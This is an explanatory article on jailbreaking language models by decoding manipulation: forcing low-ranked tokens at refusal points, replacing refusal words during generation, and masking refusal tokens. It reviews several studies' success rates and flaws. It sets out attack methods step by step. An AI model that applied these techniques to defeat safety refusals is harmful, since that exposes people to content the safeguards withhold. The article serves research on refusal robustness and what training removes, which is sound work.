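# Forcing low-ranked tokens to get past a language model's refusal, and what it shows about the knowledge behind it

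## What does a model still hold when it refuses?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots run on such models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, so a user who asks for help with a crime usually gets an apology instead of instructions. The model may still be able to produce the instructions, and researchers have tried to find out by interfering with how it picks its words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues claim in *On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* that the declined answer stays hidden in the scores the model computes for possible next words. Judging this claim requires knowing what those scores are and what training does to them.

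### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words: "all" has a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

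pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The four words have probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is five points higher than another's is e⁵, or about 150, times as probable, so a modest shift in logits can make a common word rare.

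A token's rank is its position when all possible next tokens are ordered from most to least probable; "that" has rank 4. Its surprisal is −log₂ p, measured in bits. "All" has a surprisal of 1.2 bits and "that" has 3.6. Each additional bit of surprisal halves the probability.

The model still has to pick one token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the token at rank 1, so the same context always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the textbook's "all" rises from 44 to 59 percent and "that" falls from 8 to 2 percent. The chosen token joins the context and so affects the probabilities of every later token. The network then computes new logits, and the process repeats until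 the model produces a marker that ends the response.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even absurd continuations receive some share, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. The fact that a forbidden word has some probability is therefore not evidence of knowledge. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that most of the probability usually sits in a "nucleus" of one to a thousand candidates, with an unreliable tail behind it. Decoders commonly discard that tail by keeping only the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold (top-p).

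### Two rounds of training

In pretraining, developers feed the network billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to make each actual next token more probable, which is equivalent to minimising that token's surprisal. The network learns facts, grammar and arithmetic because they help it predict the text. It also learns whatever dangerous material the web contains, unless developers filter it out first, and the filters make mistakes. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

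A model learns to refuse after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on many pairs of instructions and good responses, some of which show a refusal. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to get another person's social security number and the response declines. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better by people or another model. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.

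Neither procedure is designed to remove facts from the model. Any change to the weights that makes the apology the more likely continuation lowers the training loss. Training could do this by raising the logits of a few apologetic words at the start of a response, or by deleting the underlying material from the network. Deletion is presumably harder, because the same weights also serve harmless uses.

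The evidence leans toward training changing the model only slightly, but it is not unanimous. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a simple test, which goes through the trained model's answer token by token and looks up the rank the base model would have given each token in the same context. A position counts as shifted if its token ranks below third. *Nudging* (2024), which ran a similar comparison on three families of open models, describes the earlier finding as significant shifts at only a small set of positions. That fits a small change, though a small change can have a large effect on a refusal, where a few words decide the whole response.

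A more direct attempt to erase a skill also failed. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), the researchers took models that had learned a counting skill in pretraining and trained them to give wrong answers wherever the skill applied. The models then relearned to count correctly from far fewer examples than models without the original pretraining needed. These tasks were artificial, however, and factual knowledge may not behave the same way as a counting skill.

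*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reviews evidence on whether later training removes what a model learned in pretraining. Several studies describe later training as a thin wrapper around what the model already learned. In other work, later training added new abilities, and if it can add them, it might also remove them. Neural networks are known for losing old skills while they learn new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, though transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, seem less prone to it than other designs. The way refusal training works is therefore not enough to conclude that nothing is ever lost.

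### A model that will not name Lisbon

A harmless example makes the alternatives easier to see. Suppose a developer trains an ordinary model never to name Lisbon. A user asks for the capital of Portugal, and the model computes its first token. The numbers below are invented, and the probabilities are rounded.

| Rank | First token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 9.0 | 64.8% | 0.6 |
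| 2 | Sorry | 8.0 | 23.8% | 2.1 |
| 3 | Unfortunately | 7.0 | 8.8% | 3.5 |
| 4 | The | 5.0 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 12 | Lisbon | 2.0 | 0.06% | 10.7 |
| – | all other tokens together | – | 1.3% | – |

The three most likely first words lead into refusals such as "I can't help with that", while "The" could begin "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon". Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses. With plain sampling, about one response in 84 begins with "The", and at a temperature of 0.5, roughly one in 3,400 does. The decoding setting changes how firm the refusal looks, but the weights, and so what the model has learned, are the same in all three cases.

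Real models show similar competition among first words. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* that when a user disguises a harmful request to avoid a refusal (a jailbreak), the top-p set can include both a word of assent and a word of apology. They treat an unusually large number of tokens in this set as a warning sign.

There are two ways to read the table. On the absence reading, the model could not answer even if it did not refuse, because training has destroyed the link between Portugal and Lisbon or the link was never there. On the suppression reading, the link is intact and training has only made the model unlikely to begin a response that would use it.

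The two readings imply different probabilities for "Lisbon" once the model has started to answer, and the table leaves these out. Suppose the model begins "The capital of Portugal is" in one of every hundred responses and refuses in the rest. If the link is gone, "Lisbon" might have a 5 percent chance of being the next token, about the same as Porto, Madrid and a few others, and the full answer would appear in 0.05 percent of responses. If the link is intact, "Lisbon" might have a 90 percent chance, and the full answer would appear in 0.9 percent. A tester would count 99 refusals in a hundred either way. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to get the model past its own first words and check whether it gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong ones.

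A model that refuses a dangerous request may lack the relevant knowledge or may still have it. Developers can filter harmful documents out of the pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, contrasts that approach with safety training, which often suppresses abilities without removing them. The refusal looks much the same to the user in either case.

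### Models with a known secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built something close to the Lisbon model. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to play a version of the board game Taboo, each with its own secret word. A copy gives hints about its word but never states it or confirms a correct guess. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

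Asking directly for the word never worked. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's response, a sentence about to reveal the word, and let the model finish it. This produced the word at least once in ten attempts for only 15 percent of the models when no game was in progress, and for 70 percent after three turns of play. The team also used logit lens, a technique that converts the activity of a middle layer into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. For 75 percent of the models, the secret word was among the top five candidates in at least one of ten tries.

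The weights were the same before and after the game, so the gap between 15 and 70 percent cannot mean that the word was missing in the lower case. The training had made the model less likely to produce the word itself, as well as less likely to begin an answer. Failing to force out an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses differences in logits to infer the purpose of a model's later training, found signs of this in a Taboo model whose word was "smile". The training actively suppressed the secret, but related words such as "selfies" and "photographs" still stood out.

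However, Taboo is a favourable case for suppression, because the model needs the word to give sensible hints, so its training rewards remembering the word as well as hiding it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes sample dialogues in which a user demands the word and the assistant apologises and offers a hint. This is a little closer to ordinary refusal training, but developers don't reward chatbots for hinting at dangerous instructions.

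In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether answers that a model tends to refuse to give can be predicted from its hidden states, the network's internal activity. They used three open models and questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They first used jailbreak prompts to extract a number for each country or occupation. They then gave the model only the words "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and recorded its hidden states. On these they fitted a linear probe, a regression that tries to predict the extracted number.

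For the IQ question, the correlation between the prediction and the extracted number exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For most questions, it was around 0.7 in the largest model and noticeably lower in the smaller ones. Some probes fitted on a base model also worked on the refusing model trained from it, which suggests that the later training left the relevant representation largely unchanged. Other probes failed to transfer, especially for political figures and made-up names.

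The probes recover the number a jailbroken model would give, which may be worthless. The researchers do not vouch for any of the values, and many of the attributes are hard to measure. Probes usually did better on hidden states taken from the jailbreak prompt itself, which may mean that the model made up part of its answer in response to that prompt. The study is good evidence that associations can survive behind a refusal, but it does not show whether they are true.

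### Who picks the token

All of this depends on how much access a user has to the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with adequate hardware can run it, read the logits, set the temperature, or overrule the choice of token at any step. The maker of a hosted model keeps the weights and runs the decoding on its own machines, and users get only the controls it offers through an app or a programming interface. Some companies have offered generous access. When Zhang and colleagues did their work, for example, several vendors, including OpenAI, let users of the programming interface see the highest-ranked candidates for each token.

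Someone with enough control can act on the Lisbon model in three ways. They can force a low-ranked token at the point where the model would decline, for instance by putting "The" where it would have written "I", and let it continue from there. They can ban tokens with a logit mask, which sets the scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity so that the model must pick from the rest. Masking the three refusal words in the table would raise the probability of "The" from 1.2 to 46 percent. They can also supply the first words of the response, known as a prefill, such as "The capital of Portugal is", whatever rank the model would have given those words, and let it continue.

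## What did the first interrogation experiments do and find?

Five computer scientists at Purdue University described a method of forcing low-ranked tokens at the point where a model refuses in a December 2023 preprint, *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The final version appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024 (IEEE, 2024). They call the method interrogation. They compare a jailbreak to delicate questioning, whereas interrogation leaves the request unchanged and forces a different response. Their main result is a 92 percent success rate on harmful questions.

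These results are dated, because all five main test models came out in 2023 and their developers have since replaced them. The general approach has lasted longer, and *Strategic Deflection* (2025), a paper on defences, still describes logit manipulation as a challenging class of attack.

### Back to the refusal point

Suppose a user asks the Lisbon model to describe the capital of Portugal, and it responds "I can't help with that." The interrogation program goes back to the start of that sentence, looks up the tokens the model ranked highest there, and has the model write one sentence from each. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" lead to more apologies, but "The" leads to "The capital of Portugal is a port on the Tagus." A second, smaller model compares the sentences and picks the one that looks most like an answer. The Lisbon model then continues from that sentence by itself.

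The model may still not answer fully. For example, it might add a line about hills and trams and then write "Porto is also well worth a visit." The program treats this sentence as a new refusal point, deletes it and everything after it, and repeats the comparison. It stops when it finds no more refusal points in the response. The user has to be able to see the top-ranked tokens and choose among them, but does not need the model's weights.

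To find a refusal point, the program has the tested model label parts of the response as harmful or harmless in a fresh session. It then looks for the earliest sentence break with harmful text before it and harmless text after it. Zhang and colleagues had first shown the model the whole response and asked where it changed course, but the model refused to answer. They also tried running a classifier on one sentence at a time, but the results were unstable because sentences that look harmless alone can be harmful together.

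### Why not just ban the apologies?

A simpler program would discard every candidate sentence that contains a word typical of refusals. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because the filter would make two kinds of mistake. With the Lisbon model, for example, it would keep "Porto is also well worth a visit", which avoids the question without apologizing, and discard "Unfortunately, an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755", which belongs in a good answer.

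The team also considered a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for harmfulness. Such a classifier scores each sentence without reference to the question, so it can miss harmful instructions, which often begin with a legal step. It also does worse on subjects it was not trained on.

They settled on textual entailment, a standard task in which a model judges whether someone who reads one text would conclude that a second statement is true. Here the second statement is roughly that the speaker is giving the user what the user asked for, and a sentence scores higher the more believable it makes that statement.

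This test favors sentences that sound like answers. "The capital of Portugal is Porto" would presumably pass as easily as the correct sentence, and no other part of the program checks facts. Zhang and colleagues say they assume the model knows the answer. Their experiments therefore measure whether a user can make a model respond in full, not whether the response is true.

### Fifty questions, five models

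The team took its 50 questions from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition to build automated ways of drawing harmful responses from a language model. The organisers had picked many of the questions because early jailbreaks failed on them, and they supplied 50 example responses to each. The main experiment covered five general-purpose open-weight models. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The others were Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Vicuna-13B, which the research group LMSYS made by training Meta's Llama model further on conversations that users had shared.

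A response had to pass two stages to count as a success. First, two automatic classifiers, one of which was GPT-4, had to label it harmful. Then at least two authors read it independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They checked whether the response matched one of the competition's examples, was harmful throughout with no refusal, and was free of needless complication. For example, they would have rejected a joke response that explained money laundering as separating white clothes from coloured ones.

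The attack success rate is the share of questions that pass. The team measured it after one round of interrogation and again after five rounds, where the program had to choose different sentences each time.

| Model | Successes in one round (of 50) | Successes within five rounds (of 50) | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 44 | 47 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48 | 49 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 49 | 2.7 |
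| Llama 2 13B | 46 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 50 | 2.4 |
| All five | 92% | 98% | 2.8 |

The 98 percent figure is more generous because it requires only one good response in five, which suits a user who can recognise a good response. The 92 percent figure is for a user who has to trust the first one. The press preferred the larger figure, and Rigby, in *Boffins Fool AI Chatbot Into Revealing Harmful Content*, cites a headline from the technology site The Register that gives a 98 percent success rate.

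The intervention counts are more informative than the success rates. The average response was more than 200 tokens long, and the program intervened about three times, usually starting at the first token. Each time, it chose among sentences that the model had written from different first words, and the model wrote the rest unaided. The content of the responses, true or false, therefore came almost entirely from the model.

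The number of interventions ranged from one to eleven across questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training protects some topics better than others, which seems reasonable. They also say that every model was hard to force into complying with one request, to encourage a dangerous practice, and infer that the developers used similar safety data. The evidence for that is weak. Vicuna never complied with this request and Yi needed six interventions, but the two smaller Llama 2 models needed three each, about their usual number.

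The success rate is a limited measure of what the model knows, because roughly 20 of the 50 questions ask for persuasion, abuse or falsehood instead of instructions. One asks for an argument that cigarettes are good for people, and another for a message that persuades owners to feed chocolate to their dogs. In a sample response to the chocolate question, the model writes two cheerful sentences in favour and then warns that chocolate is toxic to dogs. The program treats this warning, the response's only accurate statement about dogs and chocolate, as a refusal point and deletes it. Success on this question therefore shows that the program got past the model's refusal, but it reveals no hidden fact.

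### The authors as raters

The authors rated the responses themselves, over more than 160 hours, because showing toxic content to outside raters would not have passed ethical review. To limit bias, they mixed the responses from all their experiments with control samples and replaced each method's name with a code. The blinding was probably imperfect, since one of the rival methods tends to produce long dialogues between invented characters, which someone who knew the project could recognise.

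The raters disagreed 87 times. They attributed 59 of these disagreements to slips such as typing errors. In 19 of the remaining 28, they disagreed about whether a response from interrogation was complete, usually because its last sentence was ambiguous.

The conference's reviewers warned that the study might make the method look stronger than it was, because its four participants were also its authors. They accepted the paper on condition that it gave more detail about the rating. Such a bias could easily shift the 92 percent by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger gaps between versions of the method.

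### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of the program mattered, the team removed them one at a time and reran the 50 questions on Llama 2 70B.

| Version | Successes in one round (of 50) | Successes within five rounds (of 50) | Average time per success (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 50 | 229 |
| Toxicity classifier picks the sentence | 34 | 48 | 510 |
| Word filter picks the sentence | 14 | 30 | 296 |
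| Forcing only at the start | 26 | 26 | 40 |

Forcing tokens only at the start cut success roughly in half. In 26 cases, a single change at the beginning was enough to produce a complete harmful response, so the refusal depended on little more than how the response began. In most of the other cases, the model went back to refusing after the forced start. Safety training had therefore affected more than the first few words, at least for some questions.

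The word filter did much worse than the full method on the same model. A researcher who had tried only the filter would have counted 14 successes and might have concluded that the model lacked the answers to the other 36 questions. As with the Taboo models, a low success rate may only mean that the search was poor.

The toxicity classifier nearly caught up within five rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the step that finds refusal points, which gives the program a chance to recover from badly chosen sentences. But the classifier needed more interventions and more than twice as much time.

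### Models trained for programming

The team also wanted to know what happens when a developer trains a model for a purpose other than safety. They interrogated two 13-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, a family of models that Meta made by training Llama 2 further on program code. The Instruct version holds conversations about programming, and the Python version completes Python code.

Instruct gave harmful responses to 28 of the 50 questions in one round and 43 within five, with an average of 2.2 interventions. Ordinary Llama 2 of the same size gave 46 in one round (the paper also reports 45). Training on code may have weakened some of Instruct's harmful knowledge, or Instruct may have been harder to steer. The five-round figure favours the second explanation, because the extra rounds produced 15 more harmful responses from the same weights.

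The Python version initially answered only one question in the first round and two within five. The researchers read its output and found that it kept repeating itself, a common fault of language models. They added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used, and ran the test again. The model then answered 30 questions in one round and 37 within five, but the program had to intervene 6.3 times on average.

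The first result therefore came mostly from the decoding and was little evidence about the weights. A tester who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge, when it was only stuck. The second result also calls for some caution, because Meta built this version to complete code. Its failure to answer may have come more from a lack of practice at conversation than from refusal training. It also needed more than twice as much help as ordinary Llama 2.

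The code models are also relevant to catastrophic forgetting. After heavy training on programming, Code Llama could still write fluent responses on crime and fraud. This is reasonable evidence that, in these two models, the training did not accidentally erase what Llama 2 had learned about those subjects. Training on code does little to make a model unlearn anything about fraud, so training that deliberately targets harmful knowledge might still remove it.

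### How the comparisons hold up

The abstract compares the 92 percent with 62 percent for the best existing jailbreak, but the 92 percent is an average over five models, while the 62 percent is the result of one method, GCG, on one model, Llama 2 70B. GCG uses the model's weights to search for text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The other existing method, GPTFuzzer, repeatedly alters human-written jailbreak prompts, and it succeeded on 50 percent of the questions.

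Interrogation scored 94 percent on this model, so its lead over GCG is slightly larger in a fair comparison than in the abstract. The gap shrinks when every method gets more attempts. Within five attempts, the other two methods both reached 92 percent and interrogation reached 100 percent.

Zhang and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. GCG needs the weights and GPTFuzzer needs only the ability to send prompts, so each suits a different attacker. The raters also waived the clarity test for GCG and GPTFuzzer, on the grounds that jailbreak responses are obscure by nature. Interrogation still did better, even though the waiver favored the other two methods.

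The claim about speed is weaker. According to the abstract, interrogation is 10 to 20 times faster. A successful interrogation took 229 seconds on average, against 1,093 for GPTFuzzer and 2,111 for GCG, so it was about 5 and 9 times faster. Adding a forced opening and a narrower search cut the average to 139 seconds, or about 8 and 15 times faster. None of these averages supports a factor of 20. They also cover only successful attempts, so they leave out the time each method spent on questions where it failed, and the other methods failed more often in a single round.

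The paper also reports a toxicity success rate of 100 percent, meaning both automatic classifiers labelled every response harmful. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the program's design, which keeps only text that the tested model itself classifies as harmful. The human raters rejected 20 of the 250 first-round responses, all of which both classifiers had labelled harmful.

### The missing control

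The researchers conclude that forcing low-ranked tokens can bring out harmful content a model has learned. In the preprint, they supported this with the finding that different models often gave similar answers to the same question, such as how to evade taxes. They read this as a hint of a large shared store of harmful knowledge. The published version leaves the finding out. The models may have given similar answers because they learned from the same web pages, but the answers may also be common sense. The similarity may also arise because the models are related, since four of the five belong to Meta's Llama line or descend from it.

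A better test would include a model that had never seen the relevant material. If interrogating that model produced equally convincing responses, the raters' verdicts would be little evidence of knowledge. If only the other models produced them, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger. The team did interrogate its models on harmless questions and got no toxic answers, but this shows only that the method does not produce toxic answers on every subject.

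The reviewers also questioned whether jailbreaks are a security threat at all, since a web search can turn up the same content in seconds. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model without safeguards could still make criminals more productive, for example by writing better scam messages. But if the content is that easy to find online, it was probably in the pretraining data too, so it would be no surprise if the model had learned some of it.

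## What happens when the words of refusal are replaced or banned?

The Purdue interrogation program lets the model write whole sentences and then chooses among them. Other researchers intervene at the single word that signals a refusal. They either replace it with a different word, however improbable the model rated that word, or ban it and let the model generate another.

### Replacing a word as the model writes it

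*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) described a replacement method in October 2023, two months before the Purdue preprint. The team, from Pennsylvania State University, shares no members with the Purdue group, though both have a first author named Zhang. It presented the final version at ACL, a leading language technology conference, as *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (2024).

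The program first forces the model to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, then monitors every word the model writes. A second model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the program compares this with the embeddings of a few words typical of refusals. When the match is close, the program replaces the word with its opposite and lets the model continue. For example, if the Lisbon model begins "I am unable", the program changes this to "I am able", and the model might continue "to tell you that it is Lisbon", even though the user never supplied the city's name.

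The preprint describes the same step in terms of logits. The program adds such a large number to the logit of the chosen word that softmax gives the word nearly all the probability. Adding 20 to the logit of "Lisbon" would raise its probability from 0.06 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Because the method can force any word, only the text that the model writes after the forced word can be evidence of what the model knows.

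### One set of responses, two success rates

The team tested four open-weight models, each with six or seven billion parameters, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set that covers subjects such as fraud and cybercrime. Vicuna and ChatGLM2 were widely downloaded, and Marcoroni and a variant of Llama 2 (Llama-2-LoRA below) led a public ranking of models of their size.

The researchers measured success in two ways. A word check counts a response as a success if it contains none of about 30 words and phrases typical of refusals. A judge model classifies each response as harmful or not. The judge was Marcoroni, one of the four models tested, so it also rated its own responses. It was given only the responses, so it could not check whether they answered the requests.

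In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of responses the judge labeled harmful, and the second is the percentage that passed the word check.

| Model | Forced opening and replacement | Replacement only | Forced opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95 / 93 | 68 / 83 | 81 / 41 |
| ChatGLM2 | 92 / 92 | 50 / 64 | 84 / 55 |
| Marcoroni | 89 / 95 | 71 / 93 | 84 / 84 |
| Llama-2-LoRA | 86 / 90 | 30 / 92 | 64 / 73 |

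With only the forced opening, Vicuna gave harmful responses to 81 percent of the requests, but just 41 percent passed the word check. Zhang, Guo and colleagues explain that models often answer the request but add a disclaimer, which fails the check. The check therefore undercounts harmful responses.

Replacement causes the opposite error. With replacement alone, 92 percent of Llama-2-LoRA's responses passed the word check, but the judge called only 30 percent harmful. The program removes the kinds of words the check looks for, which itself helps responses pass. When the team made the monitor match words less strictly, it began to replace words unrelated to refusal and spoil the text. The share of Vicuna's responses that the judge called harmful fell from 95 to 77 percent, while the share that passed the word check stayed at about 94 percent.

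A response can also pass the word check because it is about something other than the request. GCG, a method that searches for text to add to a request, got 95 percent of Marcoroni's responses past the check, but the judge rated only half of them harmful. In one case the added text happened to include "perl" and "tutorial", and the model wrote a short lesson in the Perl programming language.

Checking for refusal words remains an unreliable way to measure refusal on newer systems. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports on a modified diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. Its refusal rate on 200 unsafe prompts was 53.5 percent when measured by searching the responses for stock refusal openings, but 97.5 percent when measured by a classifier given each prompt with its response.

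None of the paper's tables shows how often the four models comply without any interference. By the judge's count, Marcoroni gave harmful responses to 71 percent of the requests with replacement alone, but the paper doesn't show how many of these it would have written anyway.

The published paper also gives two different harmful-response rates for the full method on ChatGLM2, 86.54 percent in its text and 92.12 percent in its table. The preprint's table has 86.54 percent, so the figure in the text is probably left over from that version. The rates for the other models rose between versions too, from 91 to 95 percent for Vicuna and from 69 to 86 percent for Llama-2-LoRA, perhaps because the preprint's monitor used a fixed list of words and the published one also catches words with similar meanings.

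Another of the published tables compares four forced openings and seems to mix the two versions. The figures for the standard opening are updated, but those for the other three are the same as in the preprint, which makes the standard opening look better than it should. In the preprint, where the comparison is fair, a one-word opening still did much worse than the standard one on Llama-2-LoRA (33 percent against 69).

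### Replacement can make a response false

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks ChatGLM2 for help with insider trading, which is trading shares on confidential information. Normally, the model calls the practice illegal and a serious crime. After the program changed two words, the response said that insider trading is legal in many countries, and the model went on to offer the advice it had declined to give. The edit made a true statement about the law false, but both measures of success would count the edited response as an improvement.

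The team also ran a test in which it could check some of the answers. It took 50 names from the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, and asked each model for the person's email address and phone number. Depending on the model, 88 to 100 percent of the responses contained something formatted like an email address or phone number. But the models were at least partly filling in a plausible pattern. In the one example where the paper prints all four models' responses to the same question, each model gives a different address, and one address seems to include a word from the forced opening.

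Some of the details were real. The researchers found several on web pages and one phone number in the Pile. However, they selected these examples, and a match on the web shows only that an address exists, not that it belongs to the person in the question. The phone number is the study's best evidence of memorised text, but it is a single case.

### What a ban does to the other words

Banning a word avoids this problem because the program never writes anything itself. It also looks easy, since many models refuse in nearly the same words every time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, began with the same words under greedy decoding.

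A logit mask adds −∞ to the logit of each banned token before softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the token's probability becomes exactly zero. As *(G)I-DLE* (2025) writes it, each allowed token then has the probability

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Z

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens before the ban. This step is called renormalisation, and it makes the probabilities add up to one again.

In the Lisbon model, the three banned refusal words had 97.4 percent of the probability. Z is therefore about 2.6 percent, and the ban multiplies the probability of each remaining token by about 39. The table below, which also uses invented numbers, shows some of the tokens that the earlier table grouped together. The ban applies only to the first token.

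| First token | Before the ban | After the ban | A possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, Sorry, Unfortunately | 97.4% | 0% | – |
| The | 1.2% | 46% | "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon." |
| As | 0.39% | 15% | "As a travel guide, I don't discuss capitals." |
| That | 0.30% | 12% | "That is not something I can share." |
| My | 0.20% | 8% | "My guidelines rule this out." |
| Lisbon | 0.06% | 2% | "Lisbon is the capital." |
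| all other tokens together | 0.44% | 17% | – |

The ban has moved about a third of the probability to "As", "That" and "My", which lead to refusals with different wording. The model could also refuse after "The", for example by writing "The capital is something I can't name." The remaining tokens are still in the same order, and "The" is still 20 times as probable as "Lisbon".

A tester who bans refusal words presumably wants to know what the model would write if it did not refuse, but masking only approximates this. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on making models follow a formal grammar, points out that an exact method would also weight each token by the chance that the finished text meets the requirement. Suppose the mask favours "The" over "As" by about 3 to 1, and 90 percent of responses starting with "The" name the city, but only 2 percent of those starting with "As"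 do. The exact method would favour "The" by about 140 to 1. Masked decoding therefore often starts a sentence that leads to a refusal. If the ban also covers later tokens, the model cannot finish that sentence naturally, and the result may be neither an answer nor a refusal.

A small Z also makes the result less reliable. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls Z the feasible mass and shows that a mask distorts the model's probabilities more as this mass shrinks. Measured as log₂(1/Z), the distortion is 5.3 bits for the Lisbon model's first token, and it accumulates over every later token where the mask bans something probable. *(G)I-DLE* reports that small fluctuations among the allowed tokens also grow. In a refusal, the banned words have nearly all the probability, so the model's next words come from the part of the distribution where its estimates are worst.

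### Words that a true answer needs

Good answers can contain words typical of refusals, which was one reason the Purdue team rejected a word filter. If someone asks whether it is legal to drive on the left in Portugal, a program that replaces "illegal" with "legal" would turn a correct answer into dangerous advice. A ban on "illegal" would still let the model write "Portuguese law forbids it". To stop every refusal, a tester would also have to ban "forbids", "not", "no" and "cannot", and each added ban would leave the model fewer ways to state a fact.

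Bans also apply to tokens rather than words, and one word can correspond to several tokens. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) notes that a word is encoded differently when a space precedes it. Its list of offensive words grew to 871 suspect tokens, some offensive only in combination with others.

A harmless experiment shows that banning a few words can block many others. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using a list of related words. One method banned every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word. One card's forbidden phrase included the Italian for "for" and "the", so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words. A second method let the model finish each word and went back only if the word was forbidden.

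These bans did not stop the models from getting the meaning across. People guessed the target word from 38 percent of the descriptions written under a ban, compared with 23 percent when the model had only been told the rules. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the ban pushes the model toward less obvious but more precise paraphrases. The study had only eight human participants, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Still, since models can describe objects without the usual words, they can probably also refuse requests without the usual apology.

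### Banning the preferred word everywhere

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models perform under bans in general. Its mask bans the model's top-ranked token at the start of each word, whether or not that token is related to refusal. Stronger settings ban the top two, four or eight. The mask does not apply to tokens in the middle of a word, because banning those turned the text into fragments and cut accuracy on school mathematics to between 1 and 5 percent.

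The team measured each push by its injected surprisal, which is the surprisal of the forced token minus that of the token the model preferred. In the Lisbon model, banning "I" forces "Sorry", which injects 1.4 bits and leads to another apology.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For each model, the researchers took the problems it solved under normal greedy decoding and counted how many it still solved under the mildest ban. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

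| Model | Still correct, base model | Still correct, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |

These figures cover only problems that the model could solve without the ban. With the ban, the base version of Qwen2.5 failed on 92 percent of them, and the instruction-tuned version failed on 52 percent. A ban can therefore hide an ability that the model has. The ban used here is harsher than a ban on refusal words would be, because it interferes with nearly every word.

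Instruction tuning helped in three of the four model families, and Kamijo and colleagues suggest that it teaches models to rebuild a chain of reasoning after losing their preferred words. Llama 3.1 8B gained almost nothing from it, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama gained a lot. Larger models generally did better. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the share still correct rose from 6 percent for the smallest to 93 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, but was 85 percent for the 72-billion one.

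The small Llama model's failures rarely came from a single arithmetic slip. In one problem, it correctly averaged 30 and 20 minutes without the ban, but under the ban it repeated the same few calculations until it ran out of space.

The effect of banning words depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, the instruction-tuned models did about as well as the base models, and the bans did less damage than in the other tasks, presumably because a fact can be put in many ways. Multiple-choice scores fell close to guessing because the mask banned the letter that the model was about to give as its answer. Code generation fell to almost zero, with one surviving solution out of 102 in the best case. Python has no synonym for "return", so a model that knows how to write a function can't write it when that word is banned.

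### An untested safety audit

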